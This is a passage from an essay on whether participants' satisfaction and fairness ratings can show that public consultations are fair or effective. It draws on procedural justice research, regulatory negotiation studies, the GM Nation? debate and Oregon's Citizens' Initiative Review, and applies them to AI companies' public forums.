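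Ratings matter to this argument because it depends on people agreeing about the procedure, and an organiser can find out whether they do only by asking people on both sides. Some published results offer a little evidence of such agreement. After discussion, 32.9% of the US participants at the wearables forum still opposed the proposal about asking the wearer's permission, yet 87% called the event valuable. If the same people answered both questions, at least 60% of the opponents must have called it valuable, even if everyone who did not was an opponent. But someone can value an event without thinking it a fair way to make rules.

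The argument is much stronger for binding processes than for consultative ones. In Sorial's argument, citizens help make the law. If a company may discard everything participants recommend, it can't tell the losers that the community made the rule, only that the company made it after listening to some of the community.

Fair procedures may also matter less to people when they hold strong moral convictions. MacCoun describes research by the psychologist Linda Skitka in which deeply held moral beliefs predicted people's acceptance of decisions by the Supreme Court or a legislature better than their judgments of procedural fairness did. He considers the limits of this effect unclear, since litigants also feel passionately about their own cases and still respond to fair treatment. If the effect extends to AI, agreement on procedure will help least on the questions where people need it most, such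 as abortion.

### Do fairness ratings predict what people do?

MacCoun considers the objection that fairness ratings may be unreliable because people have little at stake in an interview, may want to seem like good sports, and may rate a process as fair simply because they are satisfied in general. He replies that participants in experiments are willing to give bad procedures bad ratings, and that in several field studies people acted on their judgments when something was at stake.

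The best-known example comes from New Jersey, which introduced mandatory arbitration in 1985 to clear a backlog of lawsuits over car accidents. Claims worth up to $15,000 went to simple, informal hearings. In such programmes, a neutral attorney generally hears the case under relaxed rules of evidence, and the award becomes the court's judgment unless a party demands a trial (Wissler and Dauber, *Court-Connected Arbitration*, 2007).

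In *Alternative Adjudication*, MacCoun, Lind and colleagues (1988) examined a random sample of more than 1,000 New Jersey cases and surveyed about 300 litigants and 400 attorneys. Cases took longer under the programme, although the state's officials had expected it to save time. Fewer than 5% of cases had gone to trial before the programme, and it had no detectable effect on that rate. The share of cases that ended in private settlement fell from 92% to 45%, as litigants went to hearings they could previously have had only by going to trial. MacCoun describes these litigants as "voting with their feet". When asked about their motives, both plaintiffs and defendants rated telling their side of the story above winning or saving money.

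This is good evidence that people want a hearing, though part of the fall may have other explanations. MacCoun and colleagues compared cases filed in 1983 with cases filed in 1985, so other changes between those years could have contributed. The programme also made a hearing the default for cases that did not settle, and some attorneys may have waited for a cheap neutral opinion on what a claim was worth. The results on acceptance are less encouraging. Litigants who thought their hearing was fair were more likely to accept the award, but one side or the other appealed in more than half of the arbitrated cases, though few of these appeals led to a new trial.

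Federal courts provide a more direct test of whether fairness ratings predict acceptance. In *Individual and Corporate Dispute Resolution*, Lind, Kulik and colleagues (1993) studied people and companies whose lawsuits had gone to court-ordered arbitration. These litigants could accept the award or reject it and go to trial, so their ratings could be compared with a decision that had financial consequences. In pooled data from nine states, according to MacCoun, acceptance was more than twice as strongly associated with perceived fairness as with the size of the award, with path coefficients of .47 and .20. A path coefficient estimates how many standard deviations one variable changes when another rises by one standard deviation and the other factors in the model stay the same. Corporate litigants also relied heavily on fairness, which makes the result harder to dismiss as sentimentality among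 people new to the courts.

However, litigants' fairness ratings also depended on what they thought of the award. Those who were unhappy with it tended to think the procedure less fair, and then rejected the award. Lind and colleagues found that much or all of the effect of litigants' opinions of the award on their decisions to accept or reject it operated this way. Some of the .47 may therefore reflect disappointment with the result.

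Other studies differ on how far perceived fairness affects conduct. In a survey of 996 people who had lost their jobs, the way the employer treated them during the dismissal was a better predictor of whether they filed a legal claim than the amount they could expect to win. But in a Californian study of encounters with police and courts, the coefficient for fair treatment was .32 for acceptance of the outcome and only .06 for compliance, measured directly. The coefficient for trust in the authorities was .46 for acceptance and .12 for compliance. The researchers attributed these differences to the threat of punishment, which can make people comply with decisions they don't accept.

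MacCoun's reply therefore rebuts the claim that fairness ratings are empty talk, at least in court, but it does not show that ratings of AI consultations predict anything. A litigant who thinks an arbitration was unfair can reject the award and demand a trial, whereas a participant who thinks Meta's forum was unfair has no award to reject. An organiser could still record what participants do later, such as whether they accept another invitation, join a call about the results or stop using the product, and check whether their ratings predicted it.

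### From perceived fairness to a fair process

Even where ratings and acceptance are correlated, it can be hard to tell which comes first. Tyler argued that fair procedures lead people to regard an authority as legitimate and then to accept its policies. The political scientist James Gibson suspected that people instead judge an authority's procedures to be fair because they already consider it legitimate. In a national survey, Gibson found an association of .42 between fairness and legitimacy and .15 between legitimacy and acceptance, but only .05 between fairness and acceptance. Tyler and a colleague replied that if fairness affects acceptance through legitimacy, the association between the two should be about .42 × .15, or .06.

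The reply shows that Gibson's data are consistent with Tyler's theory, but not that the theory is right. If these figures are simple correlations, the same product would appear if legitimacy came first and raised the other two. MacCoun thinks that Tyler has since gathered enough evidence to support his interpretation, and that causation almost certainly runs in both directions. In AI consultations, people who already trust a company may therefore rate its forum as fairer than others would, and may also be more willing to spend a weekend taking part.

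If Tyler is entirely right about the psychology, though, perceived fairness affects whether people accept decisions, and organisers have good reason to care about it. A process that participants perceive as fair could still be unfair. Tyler accepts this limit, and MacCoun quotes him as writing that his model "does not address normative issues" about whether people ought to defer to legal authorities.

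Meyerson and her co-editors explain that, for Waldron and some other philosophers, a hearing has value in itself because it treats people as able to reason and explain themselves. On this account, denying a defendant a hearing is unjust even when the defendant is certainly guilty. If respect is part of what makes a procedure just, participants' reports that they were treated with contempt count directly against a claim that the procedure was fair. Reports of respect count in its favour, but people can feel respected by a company that chose its rule before they arrived. Critics therefore fear that organisers could use the chance to speak to manipulate participants. To show that the process was fair, the company would also need to show who set the agenda, whether the decision-makers considered what participants said, and why they rejected any of it.

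## The case that satisfaction is the wrong test

In a lawsuit, the people who rate the procedure are the ones who win or lose. Cary Coglianese, who teaches administrative law at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks satisfaction may be a suitable test of how well a court or mediator handles a private dispute, but a bad test of how well a public body makes a rule. Other critics go further and argue that organisers can use a pleasant consultation to make people content with having no power.

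### Private disputes and public rules

When a landlord and a tenant settle a dispute over a deposit, they give up only their own claims and have to live with the result themselves, so if both are satisfied, an evaluator has little reason to object. Coglianese (2002), in *Is Satisfaction Success*, finds it understandable that researchers ask such people whether they are satisfied. But he criticises researchers for then asking the same question about public hearings, advisory committees and negotiations over regulations, where people disagree about policy rather than a private grievance. People who take part in a public meeting can't give up their neighbours' claim to clean water by agreeing to an outcome.

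Coglianese draws two objections from this difference. Satisfied participants may have produced a bad policy, and even a perfect measure of their satisfaction would be incomplete because it leaves out everyone who did not take part. A survey of participants also can't show whether their approval predicts other people's.

Rules for AI products often affect people who were not consulted. For example, the proposal that AI glasses should ask the wearer's permission before recording would protect the wearer but not the person sitting opposite. A group made up only of people who wanted the glasses could adopt this rule unanimously, enjoy the discussion and rate it highly, even though no one had spoken for the people the glasses would film.

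### Policies that pleased the people who made them

*Satisfaction Is Not the Same as Policy Success* (Coglianese, 2014), an essay for The Regulatory Review, gives two examples of policies that satisfied participants but failed. In one, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) brought together representatives of the car and oil industries and of environmental groups in the early 1990s to negotiate standards for petrol that would reduce smog in cities. All of them signed the agreement, and a political scientist who wrote about the negotiation cited their satisfaction as a mark of its success. The main additive in the new petrol, MTBE, later leaked into groundwater across the country, and legislators and regulators tried to ban it.

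The other example is California's restructuring of its electricity market in the 1990s, which followed extensive public participation. The compromise capped retail prices but let wholesale prices move with the market. This suited the main parties while wholesale prices were low, and the plan had surprisingly few critics. When wholesale prices and demand rose, consumers and utilities suffered badly.

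These cases show that satisfaction does not guarantee a good policy. Coglianese picked two famous failures and did not compare them with satisfying policies that worked or with failures that participants had disliked from the start, so the cases don't show that satisfied groups make worse policies on average. He also infers the participants' satisfaction from their signatures and the scarcity of critics, not from ratings. A more quarrelsome negotiation might not have foreseen the leaks either.

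Coglianese gives a general reason to expect that satisfaction won't reliably indicate a rule's quality. A group may agree only on the least demanding rule that everyone can tolerate, or its members may talk one another into believing that their plan is sound. Regulation also exists largely to make firms do things they would rather not, such as paying to reduce pollution that harms other people. Firms take part in rule-making more often and in greater numbers than other groups. If they leave satisfied, Coglianese suggests, the rule may be too weak, so a high rating could be a sign of lower quality.

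This last argument needs some adjustment for AI consultations. The participants in Meta's forums are members of the public, but a strict rule would constrain Meta, so high ratings from participants are not the warning sign that Coglianese describes. A closer equivalent would be a forum whose every recommendation suited the company. That could happen without any pressure on participants if the organisers put forward only proposals the company would accept, and participants might still be quite happy with the choice they had.

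### The value of satisfaction in itself

*Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) defends the kind of negotiation that produced the petrol rule. It relies on a study by Langbein and Neil Kerwin of people who had taken part in making EPA rules. The EPA had negotiated some of these rules with the affected groups before proposing them, and had made the others by the conventional procedure of publishing a draft and inviting comments. The study covered eight negotiated rules, six conventional ones and 152 participants, according to the US National Academies' *The Effects of Public Participation*. Participants rated the negotiated rules better on 13 of 15 dimensions, including the quality of the scientific analysis and the process overall.

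Of those who negotiated, 95% named something they disliked, so their high ratings were not simply politeness. Their satisfaction also didn't depend only on winning. Participants who thought the rule efficient and good for their own organisation rated the process more highly, but negotiators remained more satisfied than other participants after the researchers took both opinions into account. Freeman and Langbein call this a "legitimacy benefit" and consider it more important than savings in time or money. They also think it largely irrelevant whether people rated the negotiations highly to justify the effort they had put in, because the participants found the rules more acceptable either way.

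But Freeman and Langbein define legitimacy as the acceptability of a rule to the people who helped develop it. By that definition, higher satisfaction almost automatically means greater legitimacy, and Coglianese's objection about everyone else remains unanswered. They reply that satisfying participants need not harm the public, and that they found no sign of interest groups gaining more control over the EPA through negotiation. However, much of their evidence on control is participants' perceptions of who had too much influence, and people who took no part in the negotiations could not report being harmed by them.

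Negotiation does less well on measures of conduct than on participants' ratings. Participants believed that negotiation had settled more issues, but there was no difference in how often lawsuits followed, according to the National Academies. They also describe a study that compared 20 estuaries in a federal participatory planning programme with 10 outside it. Participants in the programme rated their policies as more effective and reported more trust and fairness, but the programme's estuaries scored lower on a measure of actual cooperation. The programme may have achieved only symbolic progress, as Coglianese might suspect. It may also have taken on the more difficult estuaries, or changed attitudes before it could change behaviour.

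### What a survey can and can't measure

Coglianese also objects that satisfaction is hard to measure and interpret, even among people who took part. One difficulty is the halo effect, in which a person's opinion of one thing affects their answers about others, a point for which the National Academies cite his work. Someone who liked the people in her small group may rate the briefing more highly than it deserved.

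Participants' ratings also may not be independent. The 152 people in the EPA study took part in only 14 rule-makings, and people who sat through the same negotiation may have formed a shared opinion of it. The same problem arises if all four hundred people in the chatbot forum attend on the same weekend, because an unusually good moderator or an early quarrel could move hundreds of scores at once. The company would learn a good deal about that weekend, but it would have only one observation of how such weekends tend to go, even if it recruited another four hundred people for the same event.

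Coglianese concludes that researchers should resist relying on surveys of participants to evaluate public participation. In his essay for The Regulatory Review, however, he grants that the surveys can give useful feedback to the people who run discussions. If half the participants found a briefing confusing, for example, the organiser can rewrite it. Organisers don't need a theory of legitimacy to use the surveys this way, and low scores help them at least as much as high ones.

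### Judging the decisions

Coglianese would have researchers compare different forms of participation by how effective, efficient and equitable the resulting decisions are, rather than by asking participants. For a rule about medical questions, a researcher could examine whether the chatbot's answers lead people to seek treatment when they need it (effectiveness), whether the rule's benefits justify the loss of useful answers (efficiency), and whether people who can't afford a doctor bear most of the burden (equity).

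Coglianese's test can settle an argument only if people already agree on what counts as a good result. Nobody wanted MTBE in drinking water, so the petrol rule had plainly failed once the leaks appeared. Even an ordinary regulation's net value to society is hard to measure, as Freeman and Langbein point out, and the EPA study did not try to establish whether negotiated rules were objectively better. Results are harder still to judge in many disputes about AI behaviour. If a chatbot declines to take sides on abortion, one person may see admirable restraint and another a failure to defend a basic right. Researchers could measure how often it declines and how users respond, but they could not tell from either figure which person is right. The test therefore works worst in disputes like this one, where people most need a fair procedure.

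The defects in both of his examples appeared only after the policies took effect, but an organiser wants to know soon after a forum whether to run another in the same way. A single good or bad result is also weak evidence about the process, because luck affects results. Researchers would need many decisions from each type of process, but AI companies have held few consultations. In some cases, such as Meta's 2024 forum on AI agents, the company's page lists no resulting change for researchers to judge.

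Still, these difficulties do not make satisfaction a good substitute. If nobody can tell whether a rule about abortion is right, participants can't settle the question by rating the weekend they spent discussing it 8 out of 10.

### Voice as a way of managing people

Coglianese treats satisfaction as an unreliable sign of quality. Ronald Cohen raised a more troubling possibility in a 1985 article about participation at work, which MacCoun discusses. Because employers and employees have conflicting interests, an employer who wants to keep control may let employees take part in a limited way as a "strategic device to induce loyalty and commitment". The employees feel they have had a fair hearing, but the employer's decisions don't change. If this works, employees will give the consultation high fairness ratings, but those ratings aren't evidence that it was fair, because the employer held it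 to produce them.

MacCoun compares this with a 1952 essay by the sociologist Erving Goffman about how swindlers handle their victims. After taking someone's money, they may leave an accomplice behind to "cool the mark out", that is, to help the victim accept the loss and go home quietly. Goffman thought that complaint departments in shops did much the same. He also noticed that the consolation is often a new status, as when a company gives an unwanted manager an impressive title. An invitation to advise a technology company might console people who had wanted some control over it in the same way, although neither Goffman nor MacCoun had such companies in mind.

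People in authority have noticed that it is useful to appear to give people a hearing. A colleague of MacCoun's watched a judge and some attorneys work out a settlement without their clients. One attorney warned that his client might refuse because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, led her into an empty courtroom, seated her in the witness chair and listened to her story. She then agreed to the settlement. An insurance executive also asked MacCoun and another researcher how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer customers would contest their claims. These are anecdotes, but they show that people who understand the effect of voice will sometimes use it for their own ends. Experiments in which people had a say but no influence suggest that this tactic can work.

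Some scholars describe the result as false consciousness, a Marxist term for people's mistaken beliefs about a system that works against their interests. The psychologist Dennis Fox counts the belief that fair procedures matter more than fair results as one such mistake. He also criticises researchers in his own field for helping authorities win compliance instead of asking whether the authorities deserved it.

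This charge can be impossible to refute, because a critic can take complaints as a sign that the process is unjust and contentment as a sign that participants have been fooled. MacCoun acknowledges that it seems elitist for scholars to say that ordinary people misunderstand their own situation. Some evidence also suggests that seeing a procedure as fair does not make everyone more willing to accept its outcome. In a survey of union members, those who thought a procedure fair were generally more willing to accept their supervisor's decision, but this was not true of people who identified strongly with an ethnic minority and weakly with American society.

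It is also hard to say what people really want from a procedure. MacCoun describes research in which people who did not yet know the outcome preferred procedures that seemed likely to benefit them, but afterwards judged the procedure by how well it had treated them. A critic may say they talked themselves into accepting the result. The researchers thought experience had corrected a mistaken belief that people care only about their own interests. Neither interpretation is obviously right, so a critic can't assume that the earlier preference was the genuine one.

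MacCoun's solution is to compare people's beliefs with the facts. Researchers can examine whether participants know how the authority reached its decision, and whether their input affected it, without first deciding what outcome would be just. He also recommends studying the authorities, including how they choose procedures and describe them to the public.

### Why powerless participation survives

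A consultation with no power over policy can count as a success even if its organisers deceive no one. In a chapter of *The Impacts of Democratic Innovations* (Jacquet, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), Alice Mazeaud and Guillaume Gourgues ask why French authorities keep creating schemes for public participation that have so little effect on policy. They studied regional councils, several of which began ambitious programmes after left-wing coalitions won the 2004 elections. The councils hired specialists to organise participation, but other officials kept control of transport, education and planning, so the specialists could promise a well-run discussion but not that anyone would act on it. Over time, the specialists' aim became to show that participation had taken place and gone well, and they kept introducing new methods to justify their jobs.

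Mazeaud and Gourgues find a similar pattern in central government, and conclude that French institutions accept new forms of participation only if these can't bind them. Parliament made the National Commission for Public Debate independent in 2002 on the understanding that it would give no opinion on whether a project should go ahead. In 2018 the government held workshops on pension reform with about 500 people, then gathered 15 citizens for two weekends. It later added a financial requirement that changed the reform considerably, and never put that decision directly to the participants. The prime minister still said that the bill would not have been the same without their contributions.

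Evaluations of participation can also serve the interests of those who promote it. In early 2017 a small government office that promoted participation commissioned the consultancy Ernst and Young to assess participatory schemes across the state. According to Mazeaud and Gourgues, who reviewed documents for the exercise, the office timed it around the presidential election and wanted it to help secure the office's role. The evaluation may still have been accurate, but the office had an interest in finding that participation was worthwhile.

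The French evidence is mixed. The Commission says that developers changed 88 of 91 projects after public debates. The Commission's own figure does not show how large the changes were, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that participation never matters. Mazeaud and Gourgues accept that schemes can have effects when they happen to suit powerful officials, and call for research on counter-examples in other countries.

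Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, describe a related problem in how American public agencies consult people about AI, which they call the legibility trap. An agency has to show that it consulted people, so it keeps records in categories that it chose beforehand, such as the number of meetings or the themes of the comments. The demands that would constrain the agency most, especially the demand not to use a system at all, tend not to fit those categories. The paper draws on 22 documents about a tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, facial recognition in Detroit, and police surveillance rules in Oakland, California.

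In Allegheny County, officials wrote that community engagement had been a priority and counted six meetings about the project. The stakeholders named in the records were the agency's own staff and outside service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. Families the tool would score do not appear as participants in any of the documents. In the records, people asked whether the tool would collect new data, but no one asked whether it was right to treat signs of poverty as signs of risk.

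The Detroit case fits the theory less well. Opponents of facial recognition, including the activist Tawana Petty, spoke at public hearings. Petty said the city was using a racially biased technology against Black residents. The council extended the contract in 2020, and one member explained that victims of crime wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena think this reduced a charge of structural injustice to one preference among others. But the public record included Petty's objection, and a council that hears an argument and rejects it has not necessarily filtered it out. Documents alone can't show how seriously the members considered it.

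In Oakland, by contrast, the council may approve surveillance equipment only after considering a privacy commission's recommendation and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena attribute the difference to a power to refuse that existed before any particular consultation, a body independent of the police, a burden of proof on the institution, and yearly reporting. Even there, the commission consisted of nine volunteers without full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the city of withholding documents from it. Three American cases with well-organised opposition can't establish how common the trap is, but they show that an agency can produce a good record of participation while keeping all its freedom to act.

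A participant in the chatbot forum who believes the company should not offer the product to teenagers at all may have nowhere to say so on a satisfaction survey about the briefing, the moderators and the value of the weekend. If she gives the weekend an 8 because the staff were kind and the experts were good, the company gets a favourable rating from someone who opposes what it is doing.

### A company that rates its own consultation

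All these concerns apply when a company pays for a consultation, designs it, keeps control of the decision and publishes the ratings. It can choose an agenda that avoids its most profitable practices, ask whether people enjoyed the event but not whether they expect to change anything, and publish whichever scores look best. It may do this without being cynical. The employees who run the forum may have no more power over the chatbot than the French specialists had over transport. They can deliver a high rating, however, and their managers may come to treat that as the purpose of the event.

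Meta, by contrast, shares the work with Stanford and other outsiders. These partners make it harder to slant the materials or hide an embarrassing answer, but they may have their own reasons for wanting the method to look good. Jacquet and colleagues observe that many scholars who study participatory processes are also among the keenest advocates of those processes.

Oakland's first condition requires a company to say, before a forum begins, which result would stop it from launching a feature. Meta's promise to let the findings inform its decisions is much weaker, but it isn't deceptive as long as participants understand it. A critic who thinks participants deserve more power has a political objection, and their high ratings don't turn that objection into evidence of deception.

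The chatbot company could check whether it had misled people by asking them who makes the final decision. If 300 of the 400 participants wrongly believe that the company must adopt whatever the majority recommends, their ratings rest partly on a mistake, and people could reasonably say so whatever they think of the chatbot. If 380 know that the company may ignore them and still rate the process 8 out of 10, a critic can argue that they settle for too little, but not that they misunderstood who decides.

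Participants might be wrong about whether the company ever meant to listen, and only the company's own records could show whether it did. If the product team had already settled the rule when the company told participants that their views would help shape it, a charge of manipulation would be justified whatever ratings they gave.

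## The case for using ratings alongside other evidence

Someone who accepts all of Coglianese's objections may still want to know whether participants felt rushed, confused or insulted, and the obvious way to find out is to ask them. Many researchers who evaluate public participation therefore use ratings alongside other evidence. They treat a participant's answer as testimony, which can settle some claims about a process but is almost irrelevant to others. The evaluator has to decide what evidence each claim needs and look beyond ratings where participants can't know the answer.

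### Evaluations with more than one measure

Beierle (1998), in *Public Participation in Environmental Decisions*, proposes judging participation by six goals for society as a whole: educating the public, bringing its values into decisions, improving the decisions, building trust in institutions, reducing conflict, and doing all this at a reasonable cost. For several goals, Beierle pairs a question about what people felt with one about what happened. For example, to assess whether public values entered a decision, an evaluator asks whether the public felt it had an impact and whether the agency used what the public said.

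Beierle applied the framework to an advisory board for the clean-up of Fort Ord, an army base in California. Members said they had trouble understanding the issues and did not know whether their decisions bound the army. Half of the original public members left before their terms ended. The one real effect on record is that the army agreed to study sewage outflows on the beach that it would otherwise have left alone. Army officials considered the board a fiasco, while activists considered it a success to the extent that they could make their opposition known. The board would also have scored fairly well on a checklist of good procedure, because it was reasonably balanced, met early and talked face to face. Beierle concluded that a different process, or none, might have done just as well. An evaluator who had asked only the activists, or used only the checklist, would have reached a much more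 favourable verdict.

Gene Rowe and Lynn Frewer published another widely used list, of nine criteria, in 2000. Acceptance criteria, such as independence, early involvement and real influence on policy, cover whether participants are likely to accept a process as fair. Process criteria, such as adequate resources and a clearly defined task, cover whether the organisers ran it competently. Researchers applied eight of the nine to GM Nation?, a public debate that the British government sponsored in 2003 on whether to allow commercial growing of genetically modified crops. *Analysis of a normative framework for evaluating public engagement exercises* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2008) describes the results from six large public meetings, where 620 people filled in a short questionnaire at the end.

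Participants rated their chance to speak more highly than the meeting's likely influence. About 78% agreed that the meeting had allowed them to have their say, but 72% disagreed that the government would take the feedback seriously, and 80% thought the event came too late to influence policy. Rowe and colleagues found that answers about influence, timing and hidden agendas tended to correlate with each other, and somewhat less with answers about time, information and the task. A single average of all the ratings would have hidden the difference between these two groups of answers.

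The researchers also sent an observer to each meeting, and the observers sometimes found a different problem from the one participants reported. Half the participants said the event had not given them all the information they wanted. Observers noticed that people kept asking questions answered in the booklets on their tables, which nobody had given them time to read. An organiser who had only the questionnaires might have printed more booklets instead of allowing time to read them. Similarly, 71% of participants said it was clear what they were supposed to do, but the observers thought the organisers had explained the task and its purpose poorly. Rowe and colleagues ask whether participants can be expected to comment on things that are missing or that they cannot see.

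Evaluators could check participants' suspicions against other sources. Most participants thought the audience was not a fair cross-section of the public, and they were right, since about two-thirds of those who answered had a degree, compared with about a fifth of adults. They were also right to be pessimistic about their influence. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, report that people enjoyed the meetings and generally thought them fairly run, but that the government later set its policy with no clear input from the debate, which a questionnaire handed out at the meetings could not have shown.

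The National Academies judge participation by the quality of decisions, their legitimacy, and capacity (what participants and officials learn and become able to do). Their review gives some reason to think that these results go together. Beierle and a colleague coded 239 cases of participation in environmental decisions on five outcomes, including trust and the quality of the decision. The median correlation between pairs of outcomes was 0.46, so a process that built trust was more likely to have produced a good decision. But at that correlation, one outcome accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other, so many trusted processes could still have had poor results.

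Ratings are more reassuring when a different method agrees with them. At eight American sites, public boards advised on cleaning up hazardous waste, mostly from making nuclear weapons. The same two boards scored high in surveys in 1997 and in observations in 2002, and another two were at or near the bottom both times. But the National Academies warn that the most intensive processes sometimes reach agreement by leaving out people or issues, and so look better to participants than they would to everyone else. Ratings and observations of the same meeting could both miss these omissions.

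### The Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review

An instructive example of a mixed evaluation comes from Oregon, where voters decide many laws by ballot. In 2010 the state tested the Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a panel of voters studies a ballot measure and writes a one-page statement about it for the pamphlet sent to every registered voter. The legislature required an evaluation before deciding whether to make the scheme permanent. Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues carried out the evaluation and describe their methods in *Did They Deliberate?* (2013).

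Two panels of 24 voters, chosen at random to match the electorate, each met for five days. One studied a measure to lengthen mandatory sentences for repeated sex crimes and drunk driving, and opposed it by 21 votes to 3. The other studied a measure to license medical marijuana dispensaries, and supported it by 13 to 11. The electorate approved the first measure and rejected the second.

Knobloch and colleagues used three main sources. Three researchers sat in the room each week and graded every part of the agenda. Panelists filled in a questionnaire every day, and another a couple of months later. A research assistant took each claim in the finished statements and searched the transcripts and documents for supporting evidence. The team then graded each panel from A to F on ten criteria. Of the 20 grades, 13 were in the A range and seven in the B range.

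The researchers observed weaknesses that did not show up in the ratings. On the first evening, moderators had panelists choose the main issues, including the values at stake, and the agenda included no chance to revise the list. The researchers thought this left too little room for values that became important only once panelists knew more. But all except one of the marijuana panelists rated the consideration of values "good" or "excellent", and only four on the sentencing panel chose "adequate". The written comments did contain a sign of the problem, since one panelist wrote midweek that some of the issues chosen on the first evening no longer seemed important.

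By the end of the week, every panelist also reported having heard enough to write the statement. The observers thought that witnesses and advocates had mostly given the panels enough reliable information, but noted that some claims lacked written evidence. Supporters of longer sentences said that each dollar spent on prison saved the state four dollars, but never produced the evidence. Their critics had a chart that put the net saving at three cents. The panelists may well have had enough information to write a cautious page, but they did not have enough to resolve this dispute.

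Panelists' own reports were the best source on how the week felt. Knobloch and colleagues gave them the most weight in grading mutual respect because they considered feeling respected one of the best signs of having been respected. On Thursday, one woman on the sentencing panel said she had "rarely" felt respected. The researchers took her answer seriously and looked more closely at that day, when it had become obvious that most of the panel would oppose the measure. Other panelists' comments showed that some felt the moderators treated them like children by repeatedly giving the same instructions.

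The self-reports also qualified the finding on coercion. Panelists voted on electronic keypads so that nobody could see their choices, and the researchers found no sign of coercion in the transcripts or in what they observed. Yet one panelist wrote of the final day that the conclusions were not worded strongly enough, "but I felt compelled to agree". The organisers had barred the researchers from some of the writing sessions and given them only recordings, but even an observer in the room might have seen only that the panelist agreed.

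The observers' grades and the panelists' satisfaction could not show that the statements were true. The research team checked the written output, found no inaccuracies or exaggerations, and traced every claim to credible evidence. The three panelists who supported longer sentences had considered using the four-dollar figure but left it out because nobody had verified it. The team's finding is slightly weaker evidence of the panel's accuracy because some of its members had helped check the drafts, so they were partly judging their own work. A panel without researchers to help might make more mistakes.

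Evaluators who use several sources still have to rely on judgment. Knobloch and colleagues had no formula for weighing one panelist's feeling of compulsion against 47 others, and they graded partly by comparison with other public discussions. One of them, John Gastil, had advised on a similar process before the Oregon trial. The legislature made the scheme permanent in 2011, and a director of the organisation that ran it said its chances of becoming permanent would have been "very slim" without the evaluation. Two panels are also too few to establish how often participants and observers disagree. Researchers later examined that question statistically across fifteen such reviews.

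### Why bad ratings tell more than good ones

Rowe and colleagues say that negative opinions are likely to be more useful than positive ones for improving a process. People at the GM meetings wrote more, and in more detail, about what had gone wrong. They complained, for example, that there were no experts to consult or that the room was too noisy, while their compliments tended to be general.

There is also a statistical reason, which an invented example makes clear. Of 200 consultations, 100 really influenced a decision and 100 did not. Participants gave high ratings to 95 of the influential ones and to 85 of the others. Before seeing any ratings, an outsider should put the chance that a given consultation had influence at 50%. If its rating is high, it is one of 180, of which 95 had influence:

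95 ÷ (95 + 85) ≈ 53%

If its rating is low, it is one of only 20, of which five had influence:

5 ÷ (5 + 15) = 25%

A high rating barely changes the estimated probability that a consultation influenced a decision, because nearly every consultation gets one. A low rating is three times as common among consultations without influence as among those with it, so it halves the estimate. It doesn't prove that a consultation had no influence, since one in four of the poorly rated consultations did influence a decision. Participants may have rated those poorly because they disliked the result or their accommodation.

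The asymmetry depends on high ratings being common. If only 15 of the influential consultations and five of the others had received high ratings, a high rating would raise the estimate to 75% and a low one would lower it only to about 47%. Published ratings of AI consultations are nearly all favourable, which is closer to the original example, though nobody knows the true percentages.

Other evidence can be much stronger than ratings. In the same invented example, suppose that 80 of the influential consultations left a public record connecting participants' advice to a change, and that 10 of the others left a record that wrongly suggested such a connection. The record alone would raise the estimated chance that a consultation was influential from 50% to 89%. Adding a high rating would raise it only to 90%, if ratings and records are otherwise unrelated.

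### Matching the claim to the evidence

An organiser can use ratings sensibly by writing down what it wants to claim, then asking who could know whether the claim is true.

| Claim | Is a participant's report enough? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| "I was interrupted" | Yes | Nothing, unless someone disputes it |
| "The briefing was balanced" | No | Review by experts who hold different views |
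| "The group resembled the public" | No | Comparison with a census and an opinion survey |
| "Our statement was accurate" | No | A check of each claim against its source |
| "Our input changed the model's rules" | No | A record of the decision and the reasons for it |

Even where participants' opinions are not enough on their own, they can help reviewers decide what to examine. For example, if many people on one side of an issue call a briefing slanted, reviewers can check the briefing for bias.

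AI companies have done least to provide the last item in the table. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a standard form for it called a participation ledger. Each entry links a participant's contribution to a change in the AI system, and that change to a test that anyone with access can rerun on later versions. Suppose participants in the chatbot forum complain that the chatbot gives drug doses without asking about other medicines. The company would record the complaint, the new wording of its rule and a set of test questions about doses. If the next version failed the test, the ledger would show that the chatbot had lost the improvement participants asked for.

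The ledger would make it much easier to check a company's claims, but it would not prove that participants caused a change. As Mushkani acknowledges, it records what the people maintaining a system say they changed, and in response to what. A company could credit participants with a rule it had already planned to adopt. The design makes later tampering with an entry detectable, but that is little help if the original entry was false. Mushkani also warns that organisations might concentrate on filling in the fields instead of sharing power.

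The ledger is a specification that nobody has yet used in a live system. Mushkani examined the public documents of four projects that had involved people in building AI tools for city planning. Three projects partly explained how contributions had led to particular changes, and the fourth did not explain this at all. These projects took participation seriously enough to write about it at length, so companies that consult the public more casually probably keep worse records.

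### Complaints from both sides

Those who think participants' judgments help make a process legitimate can object that evaluations combining ratings with other evidence give those judgments too little weight. In Oregon, nearly all the panelists thought the discussion of values was good, but a few researchers thought it needed improvement, and the researchers' opinion decided the grade. On this view, participants should help judge the process, and the evaluators treated them only as sources of evidence.

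The GM debate gives this complaint some support. When Rowe and colleagues asked participants to name the good and bad points in their own words, the most common criticism, from 98 people, was that the organisers had hardly publicised the meetings. The experts' criteria didn't include publicity. They also left out learning, which many participants valued and the researchers recommended adding. Letting people name their own standards can therefore correct an evaluation, but it doesn't settle who should prevail when participants and observers disagree. In the Oregon case the researchers had the better argument because they could point to a specific agenda rule that prevented panelists from reconsidering the issues, but evaluators won't always have such a clear reason.

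Coglianese would make the opposite complaint, that these frameworks still depend too much on feelings. Beierle's questions about decision quality include whether the process made the parties more satisfied with the decision. The National Academies point out that some studies measured the quality of decisions by asking participants, whose answers may have reflected how they felt about the process. If three of an evaluation's five measures come from the same people's questionnaires, agreement among those three is weak confirmation. Oregon's fact-check avoids this problem, but none of the ten grades concerns whether longer sentences would have reduced crime. That is reasonable for a panel whose job was to inform voters. A company that turns a forum's advice into a rule about medical answers would also have to find out how the rule affects patients.

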